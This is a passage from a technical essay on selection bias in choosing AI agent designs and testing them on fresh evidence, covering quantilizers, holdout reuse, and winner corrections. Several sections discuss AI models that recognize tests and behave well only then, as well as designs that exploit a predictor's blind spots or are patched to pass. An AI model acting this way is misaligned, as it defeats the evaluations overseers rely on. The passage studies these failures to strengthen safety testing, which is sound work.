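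*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model that imitates human proposals. Asking it for the work of a good and extremely capable person should produce stronger proposals, but also moves the model away from the typical human text that made it seem safe. With enough samples, it might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be human. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little, because whatever makes the result more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied that the comparison should be with AI systems that don't imitate people, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the filtering.

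Selecting for capability counts toward the same limit. If only 1% of the source's designs are capable enough to be useful and the developer picks from the safest-rated 10% of those, a design can be 1,000 times as likely to be picked as it was to be drawn from the original source. The developer could instead treat the capable designs as a new base distribution, but would then need evidence that dangerous designs are rare among them.

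### Sources that have adapted to the predictor

A program that has learned from the scores may be a bad source of designs even if its draws are independent. Its designs have already been selected for high scores, so ε has to describe what the program produces after that learning. If a tenth of its output exploits the predictor's mistakes, every pick from the top 10% may be one of those designs, even if the developer drew only a few candidates.

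Freezing the source before anyone sees a score prevents this, as long as the source has no other way to learn which designs the predictor rates highly. A generator could adapt using a copy of the predictor or published examples of highly rated designs. A quantilizer with a fixed base distribution has some protection even against an intelligent generator, because it remains unlikely to select a design that the source rarely produces. That protection disappears if the developer lets the generator define the base distribution.

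### Several teams searching separately

Limiting how hard each team searches does not limit the search as a whole. Suppose 20 teams independently pick designs from the top 10% in the blind-spot example. Each team has a 1% chance of picking a blind-spot design, but the chance that at least one does so is 18%. If the teams pick from the top 1% instead, that chance rises to 88%. If everyone then adopts the best-rated of the 20 designs, they will adopt a blind-spot design whenever at least one team has picked one. For m teams, the bound on the chance of this is m × ε/q.

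The problem remains if each team builds its own design, since the probability that at least one dangerous agent exists is the same. Teams that plan to build only one agent between them can pick a team at random and build its design, which brings the risk back to 1%. They can also combine their candidates into one list and pick one at random from the top 10%. Both solutions require the teams to agree before they compare ratings. A company that adopts an outside design because of its high score should find out how many other designs it beat and how many teams they came from.

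### What a limited search gives up

If the predictor's errors are normal and independent, a limited search needlessly gives up safety. In the main example, the average risk is about 0.4% for a pick from the top 10% and 0.13% for the best of 1,000. But the blind spot would raise the risk of the best of 1,000 to 32%, so the pick from the top 10% has the lower average risk if the developer puts the chance of such a blind spot above about 1%. For a new kind of agent, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the chance is lower than that.

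The loss of usefulness may be larger. A source made safe by keeping its designs close to existing agents will contain few that can do something new. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the term *coverage* for how much probability the base distribution gives to high-reward options. With poor coverage, a limited search has little chance of finding a good design. Each halving of q also doubles the number of designs that must be sampled for one pick. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that the method can compete with simply using a larger model.

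Pessimistic bounds suit a developer who can check the predictor's errors on similar agents but has little reason to trust the source. They allow a long search, provided the margins hold for the designs it finds. Limited search suits a developer who has good reason to think the source is mostly safe but whose predictor may have blind spots. A developer can combine the two by ranking designs by their pessimistic bounds and picking at random from the top 10%. The limit ε/q still applies because it holds for any ranking. If the source is untrustworthy and the predictor's errors are unknown, neither method justifies building any of the designs.

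## Testing the chosen design on fresh evidence

A confident mistake by the predictor can get past any of these selection rules. Testing the finished agent can expose the mistake, because the test measures what the agent does instead of predicting it from a description. Someone has to build the agent first, in a setting where it can't do serious damage. The search also must not have used the test, or the test result will be too favorable for the same reason the winning score is.

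### Why a separate test escapes the selection effect

Suppose a test is right on average for any given design under the conditions it covers, and let rⱼ be its error on design j. The developer picks design k using some body of information V, which includes the descriptions, the scores and all earlier results. If the errors of the reserved test are independent of V, then

E[rₖ | V] = 0

V determines k but carries no information about whether the test will overrate or underrate that design. The test result therefore needs no correction for the number of candidates, even after a search through a million designs.

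*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the same logic in machine learning, where researchers keep back a *holdout set* of data to check a finished model. The check is valid because the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues add that in practice people rarely use a holdout set only once.

Retesting a design on independent data removes the effect of luck but not of flaws in the test. The refusing scaffold that won one of the AgentBreeder searches would probably also do well on new prompts of the same kind. At least one reserved test should therefore measure safety differently from every test used in the search.

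Before seeing any scores, the developer should write down the scenarios, the method for judging harm, the number of runs and the pass mark, and give them to someone outside the search team. That person can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that lets a reviewer confirm later that nobody changed them. The tests must stay out of the predictor's training data and away from whoever generates the designs. They should also stay out of the agents' training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an experiment in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score safer on safety tests.

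### Sample splitting and corrections for the winner

The basic method, which statisticians call *sample splitting*, is to choose an option with one part of the data and estimate its value with the other. If the predictor alone ranks the designs, the developer gives up nothing by splitting, since all the test runs can go to the winner. But a developer who builds several finalists could also use test runs to choose among them, and runs held back for the final check can't help with that choice.

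Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the loss from reserving data for testing, using data from JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. In simulations based on the trial, the estimated effect on earnings at the best-looking site was typically nearly $2,000 too high, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. Splitting the data in half removed the bias, but the site chosen with half the data raised earnings by $514 less on average than the site chosen with all of it, a reduction of about a quarter.

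Their alternative uses all the data to choose and then corrects the winner's estimate. Given that an option won, its estimate must be higher than the runner-up's, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected value is the true value at which the observed estimate would be the median of that cut-off distribution. The correction depends on how far ahead the winner is.

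| Lead over the runner-up, in standard errors | Amount to subtract, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

The winner's estimate needs almost no correction when it is well ahead, but its value is very uncertain after a near-tie. Andrews and his co-authors therefore recommend a hybrid that also limits the answer to a wide interval built to hold for all the options at once. When they applied the methods to choosing neighborhoods by estimated economic mobility, the uncorrected intervals averaged 1.1 percentile points wide, the hybrid ones 3.6 and the purely conditional ones 21.5. The hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over the options that might win. A later paper, *Valuing Winners* (2026), reports that the hybrid intervals were overly conservative in simulations.

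These corrections assume that each estimate is unbiased and that its standard error is known. These assumptions are reasonable for test results on a few finalists, but not for a predictor's scores, because a predictor's blind spots cause systematic error rather than random noise.

A correction for selection can't account for a change in conditions, as the real JOBSTART winner shows. The site in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. When the government tried to copy its program at 12 other sites, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. San Jose had such a clear lead that the correction changed its estimate by at most $3, so selection can't explain the poor result at the new sites. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program's effect differed there. An agent that passes a fair test in the laboratory can likewise do worse in deployment because the conditions are different.

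### Twenty designs on one test set

Suppose a team tests 20 designs on the same 1,000 scenarios, and each design has a true harm rate of 1%. Each will average ten harmful runs. If the results are independent, the design with the fewest harmful runs will average only 4.6, so the team would report a rate of 0.46%, less than half the true rate. In a second test on 1,000 new scenarios, the chosen design would average ten harmful runs.

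The bias also returns when the team tests designs one at a time until one passes, because the test then becomes part of the search. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% harm rate and a design passes if 3,000 runs produce no harm. A design right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the team has 20 such designs to try, the chance that one of them passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The team can allow for this by demanding more clean runs. The number needed depends on what the team learns from each test, as a counting argument from Dwork and her co-authors shows. If the team stops at the first pass, it reaches the fifth test only after four failures. Its way of responding to failure then determines all 20 designs in advance, so the chance that any unsafe design passes is at most 20 times the chance for one. If the team continues after a pass, perhaps to look for a more capable design, the fifth design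 can depend on any of 16 patterns of passes and failures. Over 20 tests, the guarantee has to cover about a million combinations of a pattern and the design that follows it.

| Procedure | Clean runs needed per design for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| One design, one test | 3,000 |
| Up to 20 designs on one test set, stopping at the first pass | 6,000 |
| 20 designs on one test set, continuing after a pass | 17,000 |
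| New random scenarios for each of up to 20 designs | 6,000 |

The second and third rows assume that the team learns only whether each design passed. If the team also learns which scenarios a design failed, it can patch exactly those. A design with a 1% harm rate fails about 30 of 3,000 scenarios, and 30 narrow patches would let it pass all 3,000 while its real harm rate stayed close to 1%. Using new scenarios for each attempt prevents this and lets the team study every failure in detail.

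An experiment by Dwork and colleagues shows how much reusing a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst used the holdout set to check which attributes to keep, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on that same holdout set was above 63%.

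A remedy called Thresholdout puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits an estimate from other data. If it roughly agrees with the holdout set, the algorithm only confirms it, which reveals very little about the holdout set. If not, the algorithm returns the holdout value with random noise added and counts one correction against a fixed limit. The analyst can submit a huge number of estimates, but the limit on corrections can grow only with the square of the holdout set's size.

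A developer could submit the predictor's harm estimates this way, because the proof holds wherever the estimates come from. But the method controls absolute error, so it suits common harms better than rare ones. It needs at least 4.8 million runs to guarantee a harm rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. For rare harms, testing the design on new scenarios with a strict pass mark takes far fewer runs.

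### What a clean test can show

If an agent causes harm in a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

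A single harmful run raises the bound to about 4.7/N, so a test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 runs to support the 0.1% limit. The developer has to choose between this test and the 3,000-run test that allows no failures before seeing any results. If the developer starts with the 3,000-run test and extends it to 4,700 runs whenever there is exactly one failure, a design with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass 7.7% of the time instead of 5%.

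The test also rejects many acceptable designs. A design with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without harm. The winner of the earlier 1,000-candidate search had a rated risk of 0.01% but a real risk of about 0.1%, and it would pass about one time in ten. If its rating were accurate, it would pass 74% of the time, so a failure is evidence against the rating. If the winner did pass, its average risk would fall from 0.13% to about 0.05%, under that example's assumptions.

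### Rare, delayed and irreversible harms

The safety score covers a whole deployment, but most tests measure single tasks. Suppose an agent will carry out a million tasks. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 per task takes about 30,000 test runs without harm, and an agent with that rate would cause harm about 100 times over the deployment. To keep the chance of any harm below 0.1%, the rate per task must be below one in a billion, and confirming that by direct testing would take about three billion clean runs.

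The runs must also be independent. If 3,000 runs come from 30 basic scenarios with 100 small variations each, and an agent behaves the same way in all variations of a scenario, the test amounts to 30 trials and the upper bound is almost 10% rather than 0.1%.

Delayed harms don't appear in short runs, no matter how many runs a developer does. An agent that becomes dangerous only after it has gathered passwords and permissions for three months will pass 3,000 one-day tests. The developer can speed up a simulated environment, but can't be sure that the simulation includes whatever would cause the harm.

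A realistic test for an irreversible harm could cause that harm. Developers therefore have to replace the real bank account, power grid or laboratory with an imitation, or measure a milder behavior that they expect to precede the harm, such as an attempt to get around a restriction. The strength of the evidence then depends on how closely the imitation resembles the real system, or how well the milder behavior predicts the harm. The agent may also notice that an imitation is a test.

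### Models that recognize a test

Suppose an agent recognizes a fraction r of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but otherwise acts as it would in deployment. If its harm rate in deployment is p, the test will measure (1 − r) × p. After N clean runs, the upper bound on p is therefore

3 / (N × (1 − r))

An agent that recognizes 90% of tests takes ten times as many clean runs to test as one that recognizes none, and no number of clean runs is enough for an agent that recognizes every test.

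Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. On some of the benchmarks, three leading models answered "test" more than 83% of the time on average. If models recognized tests at that rate and always behaved perfectly when they did, a developer would need about six times as many clean runs.

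This measures a model's ability when it is questioned directly, and the model may be much less likely to think about tests unprompted. A model could also hide the ability by answering dishonestly, a possibility Li and colleagues did not test.

Checking a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough to detect test awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, although at least 94% of the models' answers showed no sign of awareness. The strength of this internal signal barely predicted which answers mentioned a test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness that was "not always verbalized".

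The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behavior is mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming. As Heidari and colleagues summarize it, the models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated, so part of the measured improvement may have come from awareness of the test. Another study they cite found that such reasoning made one open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse harmful requests more often. A third found that it had little effect on the benchmark results of open reasoning models.

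Developers can access a model's internal activity, while outside testers cannot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. If a design passes the reserved test but fails when the developer repeats the test with awareness suppressed, the pass should count as only weak evidence that the design is safe.

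Reusing a test is more dangerous when a design can recognize it. Suppose 19 of 20 designs cause harm in 0.2% of runs, and the last is just as harmful in deployment but causes no harm whenever it recognizes a test. Each of the 19 has a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without causing harm. A team that keeps testing designs until one passes will choose the test-aware design at least 95% of the time.

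### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who sees only the winning design and its score can't tell how much of the score is error. The developer should be able to supply the following.

1. **The number of candidates generated and discarded.** This includes reworded descriptions, abandoned searches and designs from other teams that competed for the same place. The reviewer should get all the scores, not just the top ones. Estimates for the lowest-ranked options tend to be too low, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, point out, so some rejected designs may be better than they look.
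2. **How the candidates were produced.** A list of independent proposals from a fixed source allows the simple calculations. If an AI model wrote the designs, the reviewer needs to know what its training rewarded and whether it had seen the predictor or the reserved tests.
3. **Whether scores guided the search.** A log of queries to the predictor, with dates, would settle this. If scores did guide the search, the reviewer should also ask what checks the team made for signs that it was exploiting the predictor.
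4. **The predictor's record on known designs.** The useful figures are its errors on agents whose outcomes it had not seen, especially on unusual agents and on those it rated safest.
5. **The correction applied.** The developer should state the prior, the error spread or the margin, say when they fixed it, and show whether the design still meets the limit under other reasonable assumptions.
6. **The fresh results.** The report should give the number of independent runs, every failure, the pass mark set beforehand and how many designs took the test before this one. It should also include a measurement of how easily the agent recognizes the test, which Li and her co-authors recommend for any safety case. The reviewer should ask who judged the runs as well. A critique of one of Anthropic's safety reports, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluators came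 largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.
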